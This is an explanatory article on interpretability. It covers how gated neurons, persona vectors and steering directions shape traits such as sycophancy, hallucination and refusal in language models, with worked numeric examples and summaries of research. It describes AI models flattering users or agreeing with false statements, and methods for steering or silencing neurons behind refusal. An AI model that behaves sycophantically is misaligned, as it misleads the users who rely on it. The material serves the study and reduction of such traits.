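# Generator and suppressor neurons: how units with opposite effects shape a trait in a language model

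## What are neurons, traits and steering directions in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token, a short piece of text. In this field, a trait is a recurring way in which a model responds, such as flattering its users or hedging every claim. Some researchers try to trace traits to individual neurons, the small computing units inside the network. They call a neuron a generator if it pushes the model towards a trait on a given set of texts, and a suppressor if it pushes the model away. To understand these labels, one needs to know what a neuron adds to the computation, how researchers measure a trait, and what "towards" could mean inside a network.

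### One token through one layer

Suppose a user has pasted in a poem and asked for an opinion, and the reply so far runs "Your poem is". The network has turned each token into a vector of a few thousand numbers. The vector at the last position, "is", has to end up holding enough information to pick the next word. Each layer changes that vector only by adding to it, and the running sum goes by the name of residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of ways to find and alter the working parts of a model, write one layer as two additions:

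$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{ffn}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens (here, the poem and the request). The second comes from the feed-forward layer, or MLP, which processes each position separately. The equations omit a rescaling step before each part. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model often used in this literature, repeats the attention and MLP pair 28 times.

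A feed-forward layer is a large set of neurons working side by side. In many current open models these neurons are gated, in a form called SwiGLU that Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020); *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Three vectors, all fixed once training ends, define a single gated neuron, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out. The neuron takes the dot product of the rescaled residual stream with a gate vector and with an input vector. It passes the first result through a function called Swish and multiplies it by the second:

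$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The number $a$ is the neuron's activation, which depends on the text. The neuron then adds $a \cdot w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is its output vector and is the same for every text. Researchers say the neuron "writes" that vector.

A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative. Swish turns a gate value of 2 into about 1.76. If the input value is 3, the activation is about 5.3 and the neuron adds its output vector. If the input value is −3, the activation is about −5.3 and the neuron subtracts that vector. Swish also returns small negative numbers for negative inputs. It turns a gate value of −1 into about −0.27, so an input value of 3 gives an activation of about −0.8, and an input value of −3 gives about 0.8. If adding the output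 vector makes "wonderful" more likely as the next word about the poem, the neuron makes that word more likely in some contexts and less likely in others.

Gerstner and Schütze also note that reversing the signs of both the input and output vectors of a gated neuron leaves its behavior unchanged. The direction in which the neuron pushes therefore depends on its activation as well as on $w_{\text{out}}$.

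After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the gap between two logits determines how much more probable one token is than the other. If "wonderful" scores 2 higher than "uneven", it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. Researchers can also multiply a neuron's output vector directly by the unembedding to see which tokens the neuron promotes, a shortcut that Zhang and colleagues classify as vocabulary projection. This is more useful for studying a neuron that promotes the names of capitals than for studying sycophancy, which shows in whole answers and has no fixed list of words.

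### Three ways to measure a trait

The easiest way to measure a trait is with a questionnaire. The researcher gives the model statements such as "I tend to agree with the user" and asks it to rate each from 1 to 5. The answers are stable, but they may not predict how the model behaves. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about behaviours typical of chatbots, such as needless refusals and disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. He also collected 2,500 free-text answers from the same models to ordinary requests, and human raters scored a sample of them. Across five traits, the correlation between the questionnaire results and the raters' scores averaged .09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The ratings were reliable enough to show correlations of .55 or more,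 so noise in them does not explain the low average. Only verbosity had a sizeable correlation (.40), and that estimate was statistically uncertain.

A possible defence is that broad questionnaires predict specific acts poorly in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 11 models by comparing questions about the exact behaviour under test with the Big Five, the standard broad traits in human personality research (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The Big Five answers predicted almost nothing. The specific questions predicted behaviour well when they were in the same conversation as the task, with a correlation of .47 for sycophancy, about what one finds in people. But for sycophancy the relation collapsed when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. Most likely,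 the earlier answers were still visible in the text and primed the later behaviour, so the correlation within a conversation is close to useless as evidence of a lasting disposition.

Studies with other designs had similar results. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched questionnaire statements to concrete scenarios in 25 models and found stark inconsistencies. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that stable self-reported traits did not consistently predict behaviour on tasks.

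Questionnaires have a second weakness, because one answer usually makes the respondent look better. Forced choice tries to remove this weakness by making the model pick between two equally appealing statements. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models 50 invented personas each and told them to answer either honestly or so as to make a good impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to make a good impression shifted every Big Five score in every model in the flattering direction, and all 45 shifts were significant. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 remained significant. Forced choice reproduced the assigned personas somewhat less faithfully, though the comparison is a little unfair because it collected half as many answers. The study tested whether the format recovers a persona written into the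 prompt, but not whether a forced choice predicts the model's free writing. Contreras gives some reason for worry about that, since his rating items and four-option scenario items ranked the models in unrelated orders despite being aimed at the same behaviours.

The remaining method is to read what the model writes. Doing this by hand is slow, so most work on trait directions uses a second language model, the judge, to give each answer a trait score from 0 to 100. Judge scores are a better measure than self-report, and in Contreras's data they correlated with human ratings at .51 on average. But judges differed from human raters in some ways. Their verbosity scores correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for the human raters. On a trait close to general helpfulness, the judges also agreed with the models' self-descriptions (.53) far more than people did (.18).

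A judge's score can also reflect what a model says more than what it does. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered Qwen2.5-7B towards altruism in a game where one player has cost another $100 and decides how much to repay. At the strongest setting, the judge's altruism ratings tripled, while the sum offered rose by half. When they steered the model towards forgiveness, some choices became less forgiving as the ratings went up. Any study that alters neurons and reports a judge's score could have the same problem, because an edit may change the model's wording without changing its behaviour.

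### Trait directions

Researchers usually define "towards a trait" as a direction in the residual stream. They collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, average the model's internal states over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. For example, if each state had only two numbers, and the states averaged (3, 1) on sycophantic answers and (1, 1) on non-sycophantic ones, the direction would be (2, 0).

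Chen and colleagues turned this into an automatic procedure for character traits, which they called persona vectors; the public account is Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). The input is the name of a trait and a short description. From these a language model writes opposing system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation: one kind tells the model under study to be, say, sycophantic, the other tells it not to. The model answers the same questions under both. A judge then removes the answers that failed to follow instructions. *Persona Matters* (2026), which copies this step, uses five variants of each instruction and keeps an answer only if it scores at least 50 out of 100 both for the intended manner and for coherence. Finally one averages the residual stream over the tokens of each response and takes the difference of means. In the notation of Zeng, Emami and Choi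 (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, for a layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

Here $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the responses with and without the trait, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average state at layer $\ell$ over response $x$. The dot product of a new state with $v_\ell$ measures how far the model has moved along the direction. Steering replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$ while the model is writing. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away.

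The original experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with further tests on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter, and adding the hallucination vector made them invent information. Because only the vector changed, these results are better evidence than a correlation that the vectors affect behaviour.

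Anthropic trained models on data that instilled a bad trait, then subtracted the trait's vector as the models wrote. This weakened the trait but could also lower scores on MMLU, a common multiple-choice test of knowledge. Anthropic proposed adding the vector during training instead and removing it afterwards. With the vector added, the training data puts less pressure on the model to shift in that direction by itself. This limited the change in character with little or no loss on MMLU. The same vectors also helped predict which training examples would instil a trait, including some that a judge reading the text had not flagged.

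*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports independent scores for steering with difference-of-means vectors on the persona-vector data. At a fixed coherence score of 80, the average trait score was 74.8 on Qwen2.5-7B and 49.8 on Llama-3.1-8B. At the coherence level of a plain instruction in the prompt, steering scored 34.8 and 30.2, while the instruction scored 71.6 and 95.7. The vectors change behaviour, but asking for the trait works much better when the answers also need to be readable.

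Subtracting a steering vector doesn't necessarily reverse the effect of adding it, either. Sun and Zhang found that Qwen2.5-7B, given $100 to divide with a stranger, gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector added at a strength of 3. Subtracting the vector had weak and erratic effects, and beyond a strength of 2 it made the model offer more money again. They suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite direction to altruism. This is a reason for caution when sorting neurons into two groups by their sign along one direction, since pushing the model away from altruism doesn't necessarily make it more selfish.

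Some traits hardly respond to their steering vector. Zeng and colleagues tested the procedure on 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen3-8B, steering could amplify 28 traits, 24 were already so strong that steering could add little, and one did not respond to steering. Sycophancy and hallucination were among the traits that changed most. In gpt-oss-20b, the procedure failed for "evil" because the model refused to write the evil examples needed for one side of the subtraction.

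### From a direction to the neurons that write it

A difference of means shows that two sets of states differ at some layer, but not what made them differ. Because the residual stream is a sum, the gap between the averages at layer 20 equals the gap between the starting vectors plus the gaps in everything that earlier layers added. For feed-forward layers, these gaps can be split further into the contribution of each neuron. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, split feed-forward updates in this way, one output vector at a time. They found that many of the pieces promote a concept a person can recognise, and used them to cut the toxicity of GPT-2, an early model, by almost half.

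A single neuron can have a considerable effect on a model's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that, on questions about state capitals, scaling one neuron's activation could flip the top answer from the capital to the state in most examples. These were one-word answers, so the result may not carry over to traits.

There are serious reasons to doubt that neurons are the right units to count. Many respond to several unrelated things, and *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) contrasts neuron-level steering with work based on the view that learned directions capture a model's features better than raw neurons do. *Steering at the Source* (2026) extracted persona vectors separately at the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers and traced control of the persona largely to particular attention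 layers, so a full account of a trait direction would have to include attention as well as neurons. Neurons are still convenient to study because they are already part of the model. Each has an output vector fixed in the weights and an activation that anyone running the model can record, set to zero or multiply. If a handful of neurons supply most of a sycophancy direction, one could try to change only those.

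## What makes a neuron a generator or a suppressor?

A neuron's effect on a trait depends on how its output vector lines up with the trait direction and on its activation for the given text. Classifying the gated neurons in current models as generators or suppressors from only one of these often gives the wrong answer.

### Coupling and contribution

Take a trait direction $v$, scaled to length 1, and a neuron $n$ in the same layer or an earlier one. The neuron's coupling to the trait is the dot product of the trait direction with its output vector:

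$$c_n = v \cdot w_{\text{out},n}$$

Anyone who has the weights and the direction can compute this without running the model. On a text $x$, the neuron adds $a_n(x)\,w_{\text{out},n}$ to the residual stream. This moves the stream along the trait direction by an amount called the neuron's contribution:

$$C_n(x) = c_n \, a_n(x)$$

Suppose the trait direction is (1, 0) and the neuron's output vector is (0.5, 2), so the coupling is 0.5. If the activation is 2, the neuron adds (1, 4) to the stream, and its contribution to the trait is 1. The second component, 4, may matter a great deal for something else, but it doesn't count toward this contribution.

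A neuron is a generator on a set of texts if its average contribution there is positive, and a suppressor if it is negative. Since coupling and activation can each have either sign, there are four cases:

| Coupling | Activation | What the neuron does | Role on that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | adds a vector that points towards the trait | generator |
| positive | negative | subtracts a vector that points towards the trait | suppressor |
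| negative | positive | adds a vector that points away from the trait | suppressor |
| negative | negative | subtracts a vector that points away from the trait | generator |

In older models, the two cases with negative activations hardly matter. GPT-2 applies the GELU function to a single input, and its output never falls below about −0.17. The OPT models use ReLU, which is never negative. Large activations in these models are therefore positive, so the sign of the coupling nearly determines whether a neuron is a generator or a suppressor. A gated neuron, however, can have a large activation of either sign.

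The sign of a gated neuron's coupling is partly arbitrary because of the symmetry that Gerstner and Schütze describe. Reversing the input and output vectors together turns a coupling of 0.5 into −0.5 and an activation of 2 into −2, so the contribution is still 1. Two copies of a model could therefore give identical answers to every prompt even if all their couplings had opposite signs. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) infer the direction of a neuron's effect from its coupling alone, which is safe only when the activation is positive.

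Coupling also depends on how the researcher built the trait direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three difference-of-means vectors for sycophancy, defined here as giving up an answer when a user objects. The first compares replies from a model before and after it learned from people's preferences. The second uses only the earlier stage. The third also uses the earlier stage but adds a short phrase to each reply, such as an apology for the supposed mistake or a statement of disagreement. The third vector was the most effective at making the model give in and kept the text most coherent. A neuron that promotes apologies could couple strongly to that vector and weakly to the others, so calling it a sycophancy generator means little without naming the direction.

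### Three neurons on two kinds of text

This invented example shows how the signs combine. Each neuron has one fixed coupling and two average activations, one over texts that show little of the trait (low) and one over texts that show a lot of it (high).

| Neuron | Coupling | Activation, low | Activation, high | Contribution, low | Contribution, high | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | +0.80 |
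| B | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.90 | −0.30 | +0.60 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.04 | 0.40 | +0.36 |
| Total | | | | −0.66 | 1.10 | +1.76 |

Neuron A is a plain generator. B is a suppressor on both sets of texts, but it suppresses the trait less on the high-trait texts. C is a generator despite its negative coupling, because its activation is also negative. B's weaker suppression accounts for 0.60 of the total rise of 1.76, so about a third of the movement towards the trait comes from a suppressor.

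Now suppose a researcher records only how each neuron's activation differs between the two sets. The differences are +1.6 for A, −1.0 for B and −0.9 for C. B and C look almost the same, and both have negative couplings. But their activations on the high-trait texts have opposite signs, 0.5 for B and −1.0 for C, and the differences don't show this.

The last column of the table multiplies each difference by the coupling, and all three results are positive. They measure how much each neuron accounts for the gap between the two sets of texts, but they don't show whether the neuron strengthens or weakens the trait. A researcher who took B's +0.60 to mean that B is a generator might silence it to reduce the trait. On the high-trait texts, this would remove a contribution of −0.30 and, if nothing else in the model changed, make the trait stronger.

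These roles describe each neuron's effect relative to its silent state, an activation of zero. One could instead measure the effect relative to the neuron's average activation. B's average over the two sets is 1.0, and its activation on the high-trait texts is 0.5 lower, so its contribution relative to the average is −0.6 × −0.5 = +0.30. By this standard, B raises the trait on those texts. Both baselines are valid, but zero is the right one for predicting what happens when someone silences the neuron.

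### When silencing a neuron gives a different answer

A contribution covers only what the neuron itself writes. To find out what the neuron does to the model's answers, one has to change it and run the model again. Let $T$ be the trait score of the answers, from a judge or another stated test. The measured effect of the neuron is then

$$E_n = T(\text{model as it is}) - T(\text{model with } a_n = 0)$$

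A positive value means that silencing the neuron lowers the trait. Silencing the neuron also changes what later layers compute, because their input is a sum that includes the neuron's output. Without this change, the measured effect and the neuron's contribution would have the same sign, provided that the trait score rose steadily along the trait direction.

A neuron's contribution to a trait and its measured effect can have opposite signs. In an invented example, neuron D, in an early layer, contributes +0.30 to a trait. Neuron E, in a later layer, activates in response to D's output vector and contributes −0.50, so together they contribute −0.20. Silencing D also silences E, which raises the total to 0, so D's measured effect is −0.20.

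Neurons somewhat like E are common. In Gerstner and Schütze's terms, a depletion neuron detects a direction and writes roughly the opposite, while an enrichment neuron adds more of what it detects. In all 12 models they examined, the typical neuron leaned towards enrichment in the early layers and towards depletion in the last ones. But a depletion neuron that removes only part of what D wrote would just shrink D's effect. The effect changes sign only if later layers remove more than D added, and how often this happens with trait neurons seems to be unknown.

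There is better evidence for neurons with a small contribution and a large effect. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. Its output vector is among the largest in the model, yet it has almost no direct effect on the score of any token. Instead, adding this large vector makes the rescaling step before the unembedding shrink everything else, which brings the logits closer together. If every logit is halved, a word such as "wonderful" that leads "uneven" by 2 falls from 7.4 to 2.7 times as probable, although the neuron favours neither word. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron's activation at high values, the model's predictions became much less certain on average, though in some cases they became more certain. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) likewise reports neurons whose importance is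 near zero by the usual gradient estimate, but which control a behaviour because later layers amplify their output.

Conversely, a neuron could have a large contribution and still make almost no difference when silenced. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of several kinds of sycophancy, reports that adding a small set of directions to a model's neutral states reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for one kind and 86% for another. Removing the same directions from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%, probably because the model also carries the signal in other directions. The experiment tested directions, not single neurons, but the same could be true of a neuron that writes along one of these directions.

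Ordinary runs of the model are enough to compute every neuron's contribution, but measuring the effect of silencing requires a new run for each neuron or group. Contributions are therefore useful for picking which neurons to test. Calling a neuron a generator based on its contribution alone is a prediction about what silencing it will do.

### Reading roles from the weights

Researchers noticed neurons with opposite effects in next-word prediction before they looked for them in traits. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), a study of the OPT models, describes neurons that detect a word and make the same word less likely to come next. In the 66-billion-parameter version, one neuron responds to "weather" by promoting "patterns" and "conditions" and suppressing "weather". This makes sense because people often write "weather patterns" but seldom repeat "weather" right away.

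Gurnee and colleagues found a way to sort such neurons automatically. They took the vocabulary projection of each output vector, which has one number for every token, and looked at how those numbers are distributed. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is high when a neuron affects a few tokens strongly and leaves most of them alone. Skew shows which tail is longer. They used these measures to define three classes:

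- Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skew. One of them raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
- Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew. One of them lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening bracket.
- Partition neurons have high variance, because they move most of the vocabulary. One of them raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

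In five versions of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but suppression neurons outnumbered them near the very end. Five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues took this to mean that the model first boosts likely words and then reduces the boost.

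They also found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token is one they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years tends to fire just before a year. They guess that such a neuron fires when a year is plausible but not certain, and so keeps the model from being overconfident. If some trait suppressors work in the same way, they will be most active on text that shows the trait. Neuron B would fit this pattern if its two activations were swapped. Its activation would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 on the high-trait texts, and its contribution would fall from −0.30 to −0.90. A researcher looking for neurons that are active during sycophancy would then find neuron B and might well mistake it for a cause.

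The three classes depend on the output vector alone, which is reasonable for GPT-2, where large activations are positive. For gated neurons, one also has to know when the activation turns negative. Gerstner and Schütze's classes help because they take the input vectors into account. They would use the term conditional enrichment for a neuron whose input and output vectors both point along a sycophancy direction, while its gate responds to something unrelated, such as the presence of a question. When the gate is open, this neuron adds sycophancy to a state that already points in the sycophancy direction and subtracts it from a state that points the opposite way. It is therefore a generator on sycophantic text and a suppressor on blunt text. If the output vector is flipped, the neuron moves both kinds of state towards the middle, so its role still depends on the text but is reversed. A weakly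 negative gate value reverses the roles of either neuron.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a more recent method that tries to explain both signs of a gated neuron in words. One weight vector usually mixes several concepts, so ROTATE uses only the weights to search for a nearby vector whose effects fall on as few tokens as possible, which again means high kurtosis. It then sets aside the most affected tokens and repeats the search, 50 times for each weight vector in the main tests. Each resulting vector, called a vocabulary channel, usually corresponds to a recognisable group of words.

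One worked example is neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model from Google. Its activation is +2.76 on a line of computer code full of minus signs and comparisons, and −4.53 on a sentence saying that something "wasn't until 1817". The gate has one channel for words like "negative" and another for "until", so it opens in both cases. The input vector determines the sign. Its dot product with the model's state is +1.76 for the code and −2.25 for the sentence. The channels of the output vector show that when the activation is positive, the neuron promotes "negative" and "positive", dashes and the symbols that close a line of code. When the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector and so promotes words at the opposite end, such as "wasn't", "until" and "waiting".

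If a trait direction for dry, technical writing had a positive dot product with neuron 9005's output vector, the neuron would be a generator of that trait on code and a suppressor on history. Silencing it everywhere would remove both effects.

This example is a single neuron, chosen to illustrate the method. The main tests cover 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing one channel from an output vector made that channel's words 87 to 90% less frequent in text decoded from the vector, while removing a different channel made them somewhat more frequent. The parts of an output vector therefore seem separable. The evidence for describing the two signs separately is thinner, since it comes from only 20 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A judge model compared descriptions of what makes each neuron fire. For positive activations, descriptions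 written for that sign won 78.3% of their comparisons, against 35.0% for descriptions that pooled both signs. For negative activations, the figures were 57.5% and 37.5%. These comparisons don't test whether each sign of a neuron has only one function.

ROTATE also finds only what aligns with the vocabulary, so, like any vocabulary projection, it helps little with a trait such as sycophancy. Finding a neuron's role in such a trait still requires a trait direction and the neuron's activations on actual text.

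### Suppressing a trait and promoting its opposite

A negative contribution can mean that a neuron weakens the trait, or that it strengthens whatever the researcher put at the other end of the direction. The difference is easiest to see with single words. Suppose the model is choosing between "wonderful", "uneven" and "long" to describe a user's poem, with logits of 2, 0 and 0. The probabilities are about 79%, 11% and 11%. One neuron could lower the logit of "wonderful" by 1, and another could raise the logit of "uneven" by 1. Both reduce the gap between "wonderful" and "uneven" from 2 to 1, so along a direction that measures only this gap they have the same contribution. But the probabilities come out differently:

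| | "wonderful" | "uneven" | "long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Lower "wonderful" by 1 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Raise "uneven" by 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

Lowering the flattering word's score makes both alternatives more likely by the same factor. Raising the critical word's score makes the neutral word slightly less likely. Either change could make a model less flattering, but users would notice the difference between less flattery and more criticism.

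Trait directions have the same ambiguity. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) uses 100 questions in which the user states a false belief, and builds its sycophancy direction as the difference of means between answers that endorse the belief and answers that correct it. The negative end of this direction is truthful correction. A neuron that promotes correcting people would have a negative contribution even if it had no effect on flattery, and the model could also avoid flattery by changing the subject or saying that it isn't sure. Liu and colleagues describe neurons with negative coupling to refusal as pushing towards compliance, and elsewhere as suppressing the opposite of the target behaviour, which shows how easily promoting one behaviour is confused with suppressing its opposite.

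One can tell generators from suppressors by measuring the trait and its opposite separately. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) applies this kind of test to attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, in models with 160 million parameters. It examines how heads affect support for a name that appears twice in the text. A head counts as a suppressor only if it reduces support for the repeated name itself, so raising the other name's score isn't enough. Its effect must also have the same sign on examples that weren't used to select it, and keep that sign when the two names are swapped. Fifteen heads passed in one model and fourteen in another.

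For a trait, the equivalent would be to compare sycophantic answers with neutral ones and, separately, corrective answers with neutral ones. A neuron that pushes away from sycophancy in the first comparison and does little in the second can reasonably be called a suppressor. One that does little in the first and pushes towards correction in the second is more accurately called a generator of correction. Neutral answers are hard to find, though, because when a user has just said something false, nearly every reply either goes along with it or corrects it.

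### Other names for the two roles

"Generator" and "suppressor" do not seem to be an established pair of terms in published work on trait neurons, and researchers use several others. Those who study vocabulary effects describe neurons as promoting or suppressing tokens. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) call neurons good or bad, or supportive or inhibitory, depending on whether they help or hinder a model on a multiple-choice task such as sentiment classification.

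Li and colleagues calculate their labels differently. They raise a neuron's value in steps from zero to its actual activation, measure at each step how steeply the probability of the correct option changes, and add up the results. For a single neuron, this approximates how much that probability changes when the neuron goes from silent to active, including the effects of later layers' reactions. A "good" neuron is thus closer to one with a positive measured effect than to one with a positive contribution. The researchers also shuffle the answer options so that a neuron can't score well just by favouring option B, and they drop any neuron that ranks among the good ones on one example and the bad ones on another.

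*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses "bad" differently. It tries to reduce sycophancy by retraining about 3% of a model's neurons, which it selects with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect sycophancy. It keeps the neurons with the largest probe weights, whether positive or negative, so the selection can include neurons whose activity signals that the model is not being sycophantic. In *Truth Neurons* (2025), to "suppress" a neuron means to set its activation to zero, whatever effect the neuron has on the trait.

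## How can a trait direction be split into contributions from single neurons?

A model's position along a trait direction is the sum of the contributions from its neurons, attention and the starting vector. Finding the contributions that matter is the hard part. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 350,208 neurons in 36 layers, so silencing them one at a time on 16 prompts would take about 5.6 million runs.

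Liu and colleagues use perturbation probing to shortlist neurons from 32 runs. They run the model on two versions of each prompt, score every neuron from the two sets of activations, and then silence only the neurons with the highest scores. Sycophancy, which they measure as agreement with a false statement, is a good example.

### From two answer words to a ranked list

The calculation starts with words that stand for the two behaviours. If a user writes "The capital of France is London, right?", a model that corrects the user will probably begin with "No" and a sycophantic model with "Yes". The researchers subtract one word's logit from the other's at the point where the answer begins:

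$$F(x) = z_{\text{No}}(x) - z_{\text{Yes}}(x)$$

When this gap is positive, the model is more likely to correct the user. Some other behaviours need several words on each side, so the researchers average each side's logits before calculating the gap.

The trait direction is then the difference between the two words' vectors in the unembedding:

$$d = u_{\text{No}} - u_{\text{Yes}}$$

Unlike a difference of means, this direction doesn't require a collection of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. But it covers only the choice between two words at one position, and the rest of the answer can contradict the chosen word. With ten neurons silenced, the smaller Qwen3.5-2B began its answer to the question about London with "Yes" and then named Paris as the capital. Liu and colleagues found that the gap predicted the whole answer in 94 to 100% of cases, but those cases concerned refusal rather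 than sycophancy.

The direction runs from "Yes" to "No", so positive contributions push the model toward correction. Neurons that contribute positively are suppressors of sycophancy, and those that contribute negatively are generators.

The next quantity is each neuron's coupling to this direction, $c_n$. The coupling does not account for an extra rescaling step that Google's Gemma models apply after each layer's computation, and in those models it wrongly picked out neurons in early layers. For Gemma models, the researchers instead raise and lower a neuron's activation slightly and measure how the gap changes.

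Then come the paired prompts. One contains the false statement and the other a true one, such as "The capital of France is Paris, right?" The difference between a neuron's two activations shows how strongly it responds to the falsehood. Multiplying this difference by the coupling gives a score for the neuron on prompt pair $k$:

$$I_{n,k} = c_n \left(a_n(x_k^{\text{false}}) - a_n(x_k^{\text{true}})\right)$$

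This score equals the change in contribution computed earlier for the invented neurons A, B and C. Because it depends on both factors, it is low for a neuron that reacts strongly to false statements but hardly affects "Yes" and "No", and for one that affects these words strongly but fires equally on both prompts.

To combine $K$ prompt pairs, the researchers take the root mean square of the products:

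$$I_n = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} I_{n,k}^2}$$

They rank all neurons by this number and usually keep the top 50.

A high score is only a prediction of a neuron's effect, so the last step is to test it by intervening. The most direct test silences the listed neurons and measures how far the gap falls. A second copies their activations from one prompt of a pair into a run on the other and checks whether the behaviour transfers. A third restores the original activations in a run on an altered prompt and measures how much of the original gap returns. These tests take about 150 further runs, and the whole procedure takes under ten minutes on a single graphics processor for a model of this size.

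In Qwen3-4B, the top 50 neurons for sycophancy lie in layers 20 to 35, and silencing them reportedly cut the gap by 80%. A second table gives the same 80% for 200 neurons, so it isn't clear how many the effect requires. Because the gap measures correction, a smaller gap means the model became more inclined to agree with false statements. On this test, the "sycophancy neurons" as a group therefore suppress sycophancy.

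### Which way does each neuron push?

The ranking can't show the direction of a neuron's effect, because squaring removes the sign. Suppose one neuron has products of +1 and +1 on two prompt pairs, and another has +1 and −1. Both score 1, although only the first shifts the model consistently.

Liu and colleagues therefore infer the direction from the coupling alone. Their claim that neurons with negative coupling suppress the opposite behaviour holds only if those neurons have negative activations, and a change in activation doesn't show whether the activation is negative. For example, the invented neurons B and C both had negative couplings and falling activations, but B was a suppressor and C was a generator.

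The per-neuron appendix doesn't resolve this because it gives no activations. It lists the layer, type and score of the 20 highest-ranked neurons for refusal, 14 of which have negative coupling. All 20 scores are negative, which a root mean square can't be, so they are probably plain averages of the products. If so, the activations of the negatively coupled neurons rose when the researchers altered the prompts. They could have gone from −2 to 0, which would fit the claim, or from 1 to 3, which wouldn't. For one neuron, the appendix gives the size of the change, 12.3, but not the starting value.

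Two other results come closer to an answer. Coupling times activation, summed over all 50 refusal neurons, is 38.5 on the original prompts, so the group as a whole pushes towards refusal. But 22 of the 50 have positive coupling, and they could be outweighing the other 28. When the researchers silenced these two sets separately, the two effects added up to within 12.6% of the effect of silencing all 50. One would want to know the separate effect of the 28, because if silencing only those neurons lowers the gap, they must on balance be doing what the researchers claim.

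Neuron activations are often negative. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) recorded the activations of every neuron while four models continued 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. About half of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B had a negative average activation, as did 87% of those in GPT-2 medium. They then looked at neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO, a form of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, these neurons were split about evenly among the four combinations of coupling sign and activation sign.

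For a neuron picked at random from that group, the coupling therefore predicts the direction of the push about as well as chance. It may do better for the neurons that matter most, since in the other three models the neurons with the largest drops mostly had positive coupling and positive activation. Still, perturbation probing already computes the activations, so recording each neuron's actual contribution would take no extra work.

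### Do the contributions add up?

Scoring neurons one at a time makes sense only if their effects are roughly independent. Liu and colleagues test this by silencing two neurons separately and then together. If $\Delta F_i$ and $\Delta F_j$ are the separate changes in the gap and $\Delta F_{ij}$ is the joint change, the violation of additivity is

$$\epsilon_{ij} = \frac{|\Delta F_{ij} - \Delta F_i - \Delta F_j|}{|\Delta F_{ij}|}$$

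For example, if the separate changes are 1.0 and 0.5 and the joint change is 1.6, the violation is 0.1/1.6, or about 6%.

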